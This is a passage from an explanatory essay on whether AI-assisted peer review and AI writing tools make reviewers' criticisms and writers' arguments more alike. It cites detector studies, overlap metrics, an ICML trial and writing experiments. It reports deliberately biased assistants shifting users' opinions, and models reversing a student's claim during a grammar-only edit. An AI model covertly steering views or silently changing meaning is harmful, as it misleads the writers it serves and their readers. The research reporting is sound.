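Disclosure exposes much less. A journal could ask each reviewer which model and version they used and for what task, and keep the answers from the authors. This would show whether two reviewers had consulted the same model about a paper's weaknesses or had only used it to correct their English. But this depends on reviewers answering honestly. Radvand and colleagues cite an analysis of 7,177 submitted manuscripts in which 36 percent of the abstracts contained AI-generated text but only 9 percent of the papers disclosed any use of AI. Institutions with in-house systems could record the model and version automatically without keeping the conversations, but staff who disliked this could use a private account.

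## Whether peer reviewers still find different problems

Readers can rarely tell whether two reviewers used the same model, but they can check whether the reviews raise the same problems. ICLR is the best-studied case because it publishes its reviews. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) used a classifier to label ICLR's 2026 reviews and estimated that AI generated 21 percent of them. Over half showed some AI involvement, including light editing. To check for false positives, Emi ran the same classifier on reviews from 2022. It labelled none as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited.

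### How many papers get two AI-generated reviews

ICLR papers typically get about four reviews. If a share p of all reviews is AI-generated and these reviews are spread over papers at random, the chance that a panel of four contains at least two of them is

1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of zero and of exactly one AI-generated review. With p = 0.21, the formula gives 1 − 0.39 − 0.41 = 0.20, so about one panel in five would have two or more AI-generated reviews. If p is instead the share of reviews with any AI involvement, and equals 0.50, then 69 percent of panels would have two or more such reviews.

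The assumption of a random spread is roughly correct at ICLR. Gusev ran the detector MELD on the reviews, and it flagged 44.6 percent of those from 2026. If the flags fell at random, both reviews would be flagged in 20 percent of pairs from the same paper. The actual figure was 21.3 percent. For 2027, the expected figure was 39 percent and the actual one was 40.4 percent.

It is less clear how much the use of models grew between 2026 and 2027. MELD flagged 44.6 percent of reviews in 2026 and 62.7 percent in 2027, but a second detector, GigaCheck, flagged 16.5 percent and 16.8 percent. MELD flags many reviews that a model only polished and GigaCheck flags few of these, so polishing may have spread while full generation did not.

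### Comparing whole reviews

A common way to measure how alike two reviews are is to turn each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes from the text. The model's training gives texts with related meanings similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b, called cosine similarity, is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and three reviews came out as (4, 3), (3, 4) and (5, 0). All three have length 5. The first two have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while the second and third have a similarity of 15/25, or 0.60. Real embeddings often have more than a thousand numbers, but the calculation is the same.

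In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann and colleagues used embeddings to compare the ICLR 2026 reviews that Emi had labelled fully AI-generated with all the others. They also ran a simulation in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 of the papers. The average similarities were:

| Reviews compared | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews of different papers | 0.467 (includes AI-assisted reviews) | 0.486 |
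| Simulation, different papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Simulation, different papers, Claude | 0.470 | 0.553 |
| Simulation, same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Simulation, same paper, only weaknesses and questions | 0.658 | 0.835 |

The gap between the real reviews is small. If the similarities follow a bell curve, two random AI-generated reviews are more alike than two random other reviews about 58 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. AI-generated reviews are longer, and when Baumann and colleagues compared only reviews in the same range of lengths, the average similarities were 0.480 and 0.471. But the comparison group includes reviews that a model helped write, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

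The gaps in the simulation are much larger, but every simulated review came from the same prompt. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers. Among real AI-generated reviews, the most common phrase appeared in 0.8 percent. Real reviewers use different models and ask them for different things, so the simulation probably exaggerates how alike real reviews are.

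Baumann and colleagues also compared scores. In the simulation, the scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude had a correlation of 0.49 with each other, but AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores. This low correlation is weak evidence against the AI reviewers, because human reviewers' scores correlated about as weakly with each other, at 0.14 on the same 60 papers and 0.18 across the whole conference.

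The 0.49 could mean that the two models judge quality with less random noise than people do, or that they share tastes that people lack. If the quality of the paper were the only thing that all the scores had in common, the correlation between AI and human scores should be about

√(0.49 × 0.14) = 0.26

The actual 0.15 is lower, which suggests that the models share some tendencies of their own. The evidence is weak, because with 60 papers the 0.49 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.66.

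### Why similar reviews can raise different problems

Embeddings respond to wording as well as content. "Table 2 has no error bars" and "Table 2 has no baselines" are worded almost identically but describe different problems. "Table 2 has no error bars" and "these gains could be noise" share no words, but adding error bars would address both. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), which found that AI reviewers trained on AI reviews write more uniform reviews, includes the same warning about its own embedding measure.

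Because of this weakness, someone with only the embeddings of ICLR reviews would have seen a steady rise in similarity that started too early, and would have missed the largest change. Gusev measured this similarity on a scale where 0 is typical of reviews of different papers in the same area and 1 means identical embeddings. For reviews of the same paper, it rose from 0.53 in 2020 to 0.57 in 2023, before ChatGPT could have influenced them. It reached 0.65 in 2026 but only 0.66 in 2027, although reviewers began to repeat each other's criticisms much more often in 2027.

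### Counting shared problems

Gusev's main method compares the problems themselves. First, the language model GPT-6 Luna reads one review and lists its criticisms, with a quotation and a short paraphrase for each. A criticism is a problem that the authors would answer with one fix, so praise and neutral remarks don't count. Luna then gets the lists from all the reviews of one paper, but not the reviews, and groups the criticisms that describe the same problem. Luna is instructed to merge a complaint that the authors tested only small models with a complaint that the benefit on larger models is unknown, but to keep complaints about two different missing baselines separate.

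The overlap of two reviews is then

problems in both reviews / problems in the review that raises fewer

The overlap coefficient divides the number of problems two reviewers share by the length of the shorter list. If one reviewer raises 8 problems, another raises 5, and they share 1, the overlap is 1/5, or 20 percent. The Jaccard similarity, which agencies can use to group public comments, divides by all 12 distinct problems instead, which gives 8 percent.

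One drawback of the overlap coefficient is that it can rise simply because reviews get shorter. If the second reviewer had raised only 4 problems, still with 1 in common, the overlap would be 25 percent. Gusev therefore also counted the shared problems directly. The results for ICLR were:

| Year | Overlap | Problems shared by two reviews | New problems in a third review | Reviews flagged by MELD |
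|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5% | 0.48 | 6.16 | 0.0% |
| 2021 | 9.2% | 0.48 | 6.79 | 0.0% |
| 2022 | 10.0% | 0.49 | 6.68 | 0.0% |
| 2023 | 10.8% | 0.49 | 6.17 | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 8.9% | 0.42 | 6.11 | 6.1% |
| 2025 | 9.1% | 0.45 | 6.38 | 17.8% |
| 2026 | 12.0% | 0.61 | 6.12 | 44.6% |
| 2027 | 21.3% | 1.10 | 5.46 | 62.7% |

From 2026 to 2027, the overlap rose by 9.3 percentage points, while the average number of criticisms per review barely changed, from 7.2 to 7.3. Two reviews of the same paper now share about one problem on average, up from about half of one.

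Overlap between reviewers has nearly doubled, but a paper's reviews still identify almost as many distinct problems. A third review adds 89 percent as many new problems as it did in 2026, and three reviews together identify 19.0 distinct problems instead of 19.9. The drop is small because reviewers overlapped so little to begin with that they still mostly raise different problems.

### Other reasons why the overlap could have risen

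The figures for 2026 and 2027 come from the same phase of reviewing, but between those years ICLR changed its review form to ask for "critical" strengths and weaknesses instead of just strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers who concentrate on the most serious problems may well agree more often, even if none of them uses a chatbot.

In 2023, ICLR's review form had a separate field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility, which directed all reviewers to the same topics. When Gusev deleted that field from the reviews, the overlap fell by 1.1 points. The rise in 2027 is more than eight times as large, so the new form is unlikely to explain all of it, but Gusev did not measure the effect of the 2027 wording.

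Overlap also rose at NeurIPS, from 8.0 to 9.1 percent between 2024 and 2025, and among accepted papers at ICML, from 8.4 to 11.6 percent between 2025 and 2026. ICML changed its form and its rules on language models in the same year. Among journals, the largest rise was at F1000 and its sister platforms, where overlap in 2026 was 5.8 points above the average for 2019 to 2023, compared with 2.5 points at the PLOS journals. Overlap at *BMC Medicine* did not rise up to 2025.

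### Comparing reviews of the same paper

Gusev compared flagged and unflagged reviews to see whether the overlap was linked to language models. In 2027, the average overlap was 27.5 percent when MELD flagged both reviews and 14.5 percent when it flagged neither, a gap of 13 percentage points. But some papers have an obvious flaw that every reviewer notices. If such papers also get more flagged reviews, the gap would appear even if the models did not influence what reviewers noticed.

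Gusev removed this problem by comparing pairs of reviews within papers that had at least two flagged and two unflagged reviews. Across 6,803 such papers from 2026 and 2027, two flagged reviews overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged ones (margin of error 0.6 points). The gap was 3.0 points at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, 4.7 at NeurIPS and 4.0 at ICML. In a regression that also included papers with three reviews, the ICLR gap for 2026 and 2027 was 7.7 points, so the size of the gap depends on which papers one includes. The same kind of regression gave a gap of 5.4 points for the five journal sources together.

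Two flagged reviews might also seem to overlap more only because Luna matches criticisms more easily when they are written in a model's style. In Gusev's rewriting test, however, Luna's edits to old human reviews raised the overlap by less than a point. Luna might match its own phrasing especially easily, but another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, raised the overlap by only 0.8 points when it polished the reviews and 1.2 when it rewrote them from outlines. Given the margins of error, the effect of style could be as large as about 2.5 points, which is over half of the 4.5-point gap but not all of it.

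Gusev's check on ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT also counts against the idea that MELD merely tends to flag reviewers who raise common criticisms. When Gusev treated the 45 percent of those reviews with the highest MELD scores as flagged, the gap was −3.3 points in 2020, −1.2 in 2021 and 2022, and 0.2 in 2023. With GigaCheck instead of MELD, the gap was 5.4 points for 2026 and 2027.

Neither test shows that using a model caused reviewers to repeat each other. Reviewers choose whether to use one, and those who do may differ from those who don't. For example, a reviewer with one evening left may use a chatbot and also raise only the most obvious objections. Without the chatbot, that reviewer might have raised the same objections in rougher prose. The test on old reviews cannot rule this out, because nobody could choose to use ChatGPT in 2020. Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences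 between papers but not between reviewers.

### The rise among unflagged reviews

If overlap had risen only as much for all pairs as it did for unflagged pairs (from 10.8 to 14.5 percent), the total would have risen by 3.7 points instead of 9.3. The other 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews, though Gusev stresses that this breakdown does not estimate how much of the rise the models caused.

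Undetected polishing can't explain much of the 3.7 points, since polishing hardly changes the overlap. Gusev speculates that reviewers may instead be asking a chatbot for a paper's weaknesses and then describing them in their own words, which no detector would flag. The new review form could also have contributed, since all reviewers filled it in.

There is slight evidence that some criticisms come from models. Gusev cites work by Ghosh and colleagues, who found that AI reviewers take more than half of the weaknesses they list from a paper's appendix. In a sample of ICLR reviews, the share of weaknesses taken from appendices rose from 11.3 percent in 2026 to 27.6 percent in 2027. People reviewing in a hurry seldom study appendices, whereas a model given the whole file processes them along with the rest. Complaints about clarity also fell from 24 percent of criticisms in 2020–2022 to 10 percent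 in 2027, while requests for more statistical rigour rose from 2 to 7 percent. However, papers may simply have become clearer if authors used models to edit them.

### How far to trust a model's count

All of these figures depend on a language model's reading of the reviews. Gusev checked the first step by comparing Luna's lists with 1,930 criticisms that people had marked in reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals. Luna had found 96.7 percent of them.

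No such check exists for the second step, because no public dataset records which criticisms people consider the same across reviews. Gusev had three other models group the criticisms instead. When each model did both steps alone on a test sample, the average overlap depended on the model, ranging from 10.9 to 14.8 percent. The rise from 2026 to 2027 varied less between models, at 7.0 points with Luna and 7.9 to 9.6 with the others.

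Agreement among four models is weaker support than it seems, because the models may make the same mistakes. If they all treat two criticisms as the same where a scientist would see a difference, comparing their answers will not reveal the error. A better test would be to have people label a few hundred pairs of criticisms from both 2026 and 2027.

### Reviews by different models of the same *Nature* papers

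Gusev could not be certain which reviews a model had written. Kim, Yoon and colleagues avoided this uncertainty in their study of *Nature*-family papers by having GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro write the AI reviews. They paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another. The criticisms matched in 3.4 percent of pairs from two human reviewers, 5.1 percent of pairs from a human and a model, and 20.9 percent of pairs from two different models.

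These percentages are shares of all possible pairs of criticisms, one from each review, so they are not comparable with Gusev's. If one review lists 8 problems and the other lists 5, they form 40 pairs, and one shared problem gives 2.5 percent here but 20 percent on Gusev's measure.

The sixfold difference between models and people is also partly a matter of list length. The human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average, but the models could list at most five and averaged 4.2. Longer lists form many more pairs, most of which can't match. To allow for this, one can multiply each share by the length of the other reviewer's list, which gives the average number of matches for a single criticism:

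two human reviewers: 0.034 × 8.8 = 0.30

two models: 0.209 × 4.2 = 0.88

By this rough calculation, the models repeat each other about three times as much as people do, not six. Even that may be too high, because people might also agree more often if they had to choose their five most important points.

A single AI reviewer added about as much variety to a panel as a human did. On average, 25.8 percent of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another human's review, and 27.1 percent appeared in an AI's. Adding more AI reviewers increased variety less than adding more people would. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on the parts of the paper addressed by 83.0 percent of the human criticisms, but they made the same criticism in only 46.3 percent of cases. In their comments on the reviews, the scientists complained 28 times that the AI reviewers repeated each other.

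About 26 percent of the models' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and the scientists judged 81.8 percent of these correct. King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. If they are right, an editor may do well to replace a weak human reviewer with a model. But even an excellent second review adds little if it makes the same points as the first.

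The *Nature* comparison shows what models do when they review a paper alone. It cannot show how much two scientists' reviews overlap when each reads the paper and then consults a chatbot, because their own judgement could filter or replace the chatbot's suggestions. It also cannot show how much two reviewers overlap when they use the same model, because each model reviewed each paper only once. That overlap is presumably higher than the overlap between different models.

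### A randomised trial at ICML 2026

Randomly assigning who uses a language model is the surest way to separate the model's effect from differences between the reviewers who choose to use one and those who don't. Kim, Deng and colleagues came close to this at ICML 2026 by randomly assigning the conference's two policies, a complete ban on language models and a permissive policy that allowed limited help from them.

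They ran two experiments. In the first, they took 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted the permissive policy and switched a random 10 percent of them to the ban. In the second, they randomly assigned one of the two policies to each of 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either, then compared the two groups' reviews on 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

The choice of policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates or scores. In the first experiment, the conference accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of the others. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 6. In the second, the same paper's scores under the two policies differed by 0.002 points on average, with a 95 percent interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer in the first experiment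 and 5.5 percent longer in the second.

These results seem to conflict with studies of reviewers who chose for themselves whether to use a model. Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. After adjusting for research area, Sharma and colleagues estimated that LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR rated papers written without a model 0.25 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 10, than other reviews did. They also found that reviews written entirely by a model give good and bad papers similar ratings, and that this happens much less when reviewers use a model only for help.

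The conflict may be only apparent, because many ICML reviewers ignored the rules. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classed 48.2 percent of the reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4 percent under the permissive policy. The policy therefore changed the detected use of models in only about 13 percent of reviews. If it affected scores only through that use, the effect on the reviews that changed could be as large as

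0.071 / 0.128 = 0.55 points

in favour of the paper, or about as much against it. A shift of 0.25 points would fit easily within those limits. The survey after the conference suggests a tighter limit, because 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban reported using a model, compared with 91.5 percent under the permissive policy. Dividing by that difference gives at most 0.10 points. But the survey counts any use, however light, and covers all reviewers who responded, not just the randomly assigned ones. The trial is good evidence that switching from a ban to limited use has little effect on scores. It is much weaker evidence about reviewers who let a model write the review, which both policies prohibited.

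### What the trial leaves open about independence

Average scores are almost no use for judging whether reviewers still think independently. The average is 4 whether two reviewers give a paper 3 and 5 or both give it 4 because they asked the same chatbot.

The spread of papers' average scores is a little more informative. When reviewers' scores move together, high and low scores for the same paper cancel out less, so the averages should spread further apart. In the trial, the standard deviation of the averages was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the permissive policy, which gives no sign that scores had begun to move together. However, if models also push individual scores towards the middle, as Sharma and colleagues' results suggest, that could offset any increase in the spread.

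Kim, Deng and colleagues did not report how many criticisms the reviews had in common, so their results neither support nor contradict Gusev's. Reviewers can repeat each other's criticisms and still give the same scores as before. Outsiders can't compare this overlap between policies because the public ICML records don't show which policy applied to each review.

The organisers do have that information, and they could apply Gusev's method to the reviews from the first experiment. According to Pangram, 41 percent of the reviews of papers switched to the ban were at least partly AI-written, compared with 63 percent for papers under the permissive policy. If use were spread at random, both reviews in a pair would be AI-assisted in 17 percent of pairs under the ban and 40 percent under the permissive policy. If the whole 4.0-point gap that Gusev found at ICML came from the models, average overlap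 should then be higher under the permissive policy by about

(0.40 − 0.17) × 4.0 = 0.9 points

The 1,686 switched papers would be enough to measure the difference to within about half a point, judging by the precision of Gusev's estimates for similar numbers of papers. A result near zero would suggest that most of Gusev's gap is explained by the kind of reviewer who uses a model. A result near 0.9 would be the first direct evidence that the models themselves lead reviewers to the same problems.

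## Whether writing with a model changes what people argue

Many reviewers and opinion writers have a view before they open a chatbot, and the model may only help them express it. If the model changes what they argue, the effect on independence depends on whether it moves different writers the same way. Suppose three commentators' support for a proposed tax is 20, 50 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. If a model moves each of them halfway towards 60, they end up at 40, 55 and 70, and half of their disagreement disappears. If it adds 5 points to each, they disagree as much as before, but all three texts overstate the writers' support by 5 points. Random changes would misrepresent the commentators without making them more alike.

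### How many different arguments people and models make

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared opinion essays by people with essays that five models wrote on the same questions. The human essays were 1,039 short responses to 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 longer responses from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. The models wrote 23,381 essays.

A Gemini model extracted the main argument of each essay and judged which arguments in the same debate largely overlapped. Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs by hand, and the model agreed with each of them on 93 percent. An argument counts as unique if it overlaps with no other in its group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim, Chang and colleagues calculate the unique share expected in samples of a fixed size m. For one argument, the chance of being unique in such a sample is

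C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where n is the number of arguments in the group, d is the number that match this one, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The unique share is the average of this chance over all arguments. Suppose that nine people respond to a question, two make the same argument and the other seven each make a different one. In samples of five, each of the two matching arguments is unique with a chance of C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70 = 0.5. The unique share is then (7 + 2 × 0.5) / 9, or 89 percent.

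The actual shares of unique arguments were:

| Arguments compared | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting arguments in essays with the same main argument, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments in essays with the same main argument, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended sensible hygiene but not total sterility. Two of the nine people made the same argument, while others wrote about religious purification or the history of advertising.

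The contrast between 65.3 and 3.4 percent probably exaggerates the difference. Kim, Chang and colleagues chose one representative argument per model from several essays, which discarded its less typical answers. Editors had invited the human contributors, presumably in part because they would disagree. When the researchers asked the models for varied essays, the unique share rose to between 45 percent for GPT and 82 percent for Gemini. But a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments people had made. Together, the five models produced 98.1 percent of the arguments several people had made and 67.8 percent of those only one person had made.

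Another of their tests is closer to how institutions might share a model. They had each model write an essay from a person's main argument, a short biography and a description of the tone. When one model wrote for different people with the same main argument, 18.4 percent of the supporting arguments were unique, compared with 41.0 percent in the people's own essays. Two organisations could therefore reach a position separately and still publish the same reasons for it. However, this result comes from only 16 debates, and nobody edited or rejected what the models wrote.

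### The first experiments with assisted writers

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had 38 experienced writers produce 300 essays on ten topics. The writers worked alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a related model that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Those using a model had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all.

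Padmakumar and He summarised each essay as a list of key points and measured how similar the list was to those of other essays on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT, about 8 percent, was statistically significant. Both models supplied about a third of the text, so the amount of help cannot explain the difference. The difference may come from post-training, as may the overuse of certain words. The points that people contributed themselves were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3, which suggests that the model made the essays more similar by replacing some of the writers' text rather than by changing how they thought.

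A model can also make texts more similar without writing them. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some could first request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Readers rated stories by people with access to five ideas as 8.1 percent more novel than stories by unaided writers. Yet access to one idea made a story 0.9 points more similar to the others in its group on a 100-point scale, and access to five made it 0.7 points more similar. These increases are noticeable because the unaided stories' scores all lay within 8.1 points of each other. Fiction has no correct answer, though, so the experiment doesn't show that people assessing evidence would converge as much.

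Shared suggestions can also reduce differences between countries. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) compared essays by Indian and American writers and found that AI suggestions increased similarity within each country, and increased it even more between the two.

### Whether the writer's own opinion moves

People in all these experiments might have kept their opinions and accepted the model's text only because it was convenient. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested this by asking 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

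People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side. Convenience was only part of the reason, since participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post argued the assistant's side more often. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Both assistants shifted the average answer by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

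A follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, covered two experiments with 2,582 participants on issues including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026), participants' answers moved almost half a point on a five-point scale towards the assistant's position. The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of its suggestions. Those people probably did not already agree with the assistant, because Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with it accepted fewer suggestions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not help.

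Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this influence works. They replayed writing sessions to 19 participants in interviews and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared when people paused, often before they had worked out their own ideas, and the writers began judging the suggestion instead. Topics that the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Writers nevertheless felt in full control. Even honest answers to a form asking authors to disclose AI use would therefore miss some of its influence.

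These experiments used deliberately biased assistants. Two institutions whose assistants were biased toward opposite sides would move further apart, as the two groups in the 2023 experiment did. Ordinary assistants would make institutions more alike only if the assistants shared a tendency.

### Edits that change the meaning

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, looked for such a tendency in ordinary models. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and then revised after an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

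Judging by embeddings, the students' revisions were small and went in various directions, while the models' revisions were larger and went in much the same direction, whichever model made them. Abdulhai and colleagues also measured the change in vocabulary on a scale from 0 (the same words in the same proportions) to 1 (no words in common). The students' revisions typically scored 0.2 to 0.3. Those by Claude Haiku, the model that changed the meaning least, averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7.

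The models tended to make the essays more favourable to self-driving cars. In general revisions, they used 37 to 54 percent more positive words, though also more negative ones. Even when told to fix only the grammar, they could change an argument. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku changed this to "the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages", but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

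Abdulhai and colleagues do not report how often a revision reversed a claim like this, and embeddings reflect style as well as content. In Gusev's test, polishing hardly changed how much reviewers' criticisms overlapped. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a similar result from Sourati and colleagues, who found in 880,000 texts that the core content stayed the same while the style became more uniform. The common direction is therefore strong evidence that wording and tone converged, but weak evidence that the students' conclusions did.

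Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 had access to GPT-4o mini and 45 wrote without a model. Neutral essays were 68.9 percent more common, in relative terms, among people who relied heavily on the model than in the control group. People who had access to the model but used it lightly or not at all wrote essays similar to the control group's. An earlier workshop version of the paper, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, reported on 50 users.

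The researchers randomised access to the model, but participants decided how much to use it. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write the essay. A fairer comparison would include everyone who had access. Only 27 of the 55 were heavy users, so if the others were neutral as often as the control group, the increase would be

(27 / 55) × 68.9 = 34 percent

With groups this small, an increase of that size could well be due to chance.

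### More neutral or more extreme

A much larger experiment found a shift in the opposite direction. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults about political proposals. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to write another version, which the participant could edit. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved. On a scale from 0 to 100, they judged writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when AI had helped.

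The two experiments differ in whether the model was always given the writer's position. Röttger and colleagues always provided it, and the model could then state it more forcefully. Participants in the happiness trial could ask for an essay without saying what they thought, and the model may then have written a balanced answer. The essays in *Argument Collapse* fit this explanation, because models that received only the question took a strong side in 63.4 percent of yes-or-no debates, compared with 76.1 percent for people. A model may therefore make writers' positions more similar if they have not yet formed a view, but move supporters and opponents further apart if they have.

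Even so, assistance made the writers in the British experiment seem more alike in other ways. It raised the apparent confidence of the least confident writers by 18.3 points and that of the most confident by only 2.6. The standard deviation of the confidence ratings fell from 24.1 to 20.5, and ratings became significantly more similar on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. The three models mostly had the same effects, so choosing different models would not have prevented this. A reader comparing two assisted reports can infer less from confident wording about how sure each author is.

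The changes were smaller when the writer gave the model more input. Across the 20 qualities rated on the 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model received only a number for the writer's agreement, and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph. Participants edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs. In a follow-up experiment, warning participants that AI could make their opinions seem more extreme did not make them edit more.

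Röttger and colleagues generated several versions and chose the one closest to the writer's own position, which cut the increase in extremity from 7.4 to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI version to their own in only 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. Companies that compete for users may therefore have little reason to adopt the method.

### Style in local news

The evidence of convergence in newspapers concerns style. Ansari and colleagues compared about 600 paragraphs from opinion articles that GPTZero had confidently classified as human-written or AI-generated. They measured vocabulary with Brunet's index, which is based on a text's length and the number of different words in it. Average scores in local and major newspapers differed by 11.7 points for human-written paragraphs (55.1 and 66.8) but by only 2.0 points for AI-generated ones (75.1 and 77.1).

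The narrowing comes partly from how the paragraphs were chosen. A detector picks out text that has a model's typical style, so the paragraphs it flags with the highest confidence should resemble each other. The AI-generated paragraphs also contained about 24 percent more modifiers, function words, nouns and punctuation, which suggests they were simply longer. Length affects Brunet's index, so it may account for some of the difference between human and AI text.

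None of this shows that local and major newspapers published the same facts or opinions. In a simulation reported in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), content could become more varied when AI agents imitated news outlets, although the style became more standardised.

Both studies suggest that some factual detail disappears. Ansari and colleagues counted 5.3 named people, nationalities and groups per AI-generated paragraph, compared with 6.6 per human one, despite the apparent difference in length. The simulated articles also contained fewer figures and less information about the people and organisations involved. Readers need these details to tell whether two articles rely on the same source.

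### From the laboratory to an institution

Most participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who wrote short texts without supervision. Editors, and perhaps lawyers, review a ministry's report or a newspaper's editorial, which must also follow a house style. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may check AI text more carefully when their job or reputation is at stake.

Institutional review could undo some of a model's changes. An editor who knows the subject might notice that a sentence about self-driving cars contradicts the conclusion, and a lawyer might tone down an overconfident claim. But an editor who sees only the revised draft cannot tell that the writer originally made a different argument. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) points out that generative AI combines sources instead of ranking them as a search engine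 does, which makes omissions harder to detect. Editors can also make texts more alike if they use the same model, and a house style does so even without a model.

Peer reviews offer some evidence from professional work, though editors don't usually rewrite them. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 human-written ICLR reviews with about 9,000 AI-generated reviews of the same papers. The AI-generated reviews were 136 percent more likely to comment on reproducibility, while the human ones were 58 percent more likely to criticise clarity. A conference that receives more AI-generated reviews may therefore judge papers by somewhat different criteria. However, the comparison provides little evidence about reviewers who form their own judgement and use a model to express it.

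A field study could follow several institutions writing about the same matter, such as hospitals commenting on a proposed staffing rule. Each writer would record a position and reasons before opening a chatbot, because even a rejected suggestion can influence a first draft. Researchers would then randomly assign each draft to be revised with a model or with a colleague, and keep the first draft, the revised draft and the published text. Readers who did not know which version they had would list the position and reasons in each.

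Suppose two hospitals' first drafts share 20 percent of their reasons. If that figure rises to 35 percent after revision with a model but only to 24 percent after revision with a colleague, the model has added 11 points more than the colleague. If the published texts then share 27 percent in the model condition and 24 percent in the colleague condition, editors and lawyers have reduced that difference to 3 points. The study would need many such cases, since one unusual rule could produce the whole difference. It should also give some pairs of hospitals the same model and others different models, to separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of using any model.

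## When agreement between dependent sources counts as evidence

If two hospitals give an agency the same reasons after using the same model, the agency still has to decide how much their agreement should count. Mathematicians and philosophers studied this problem long before chatbots, mostly using juries and experts as examples.

### The jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting large groups comes from Nicolas de Condorcet in the 18th century. Suppose that jurors vote on whether a defendant is guilty, and that each has the same probability of being right, greater than one half. Suppose also that their votes are evidentially independent, meaning independent given the truth. The probability that the majority is right then approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 66 percent of the time, the majority of an 11-person jury is right 87 percent of the time, and the majority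 of a 101-person jury is almost never wrong.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) uses a simple case to show that Condorcet's independence condition is demanding. If you knew that a defendant was guilty, but the first ten jurors had all voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence in court was misleading and expect the 11th juror to acquit too. But under Condorcet's condition, the first ten votes should not change your estimate of how the 11th juror will vote.

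### When everyone judges the same evidence

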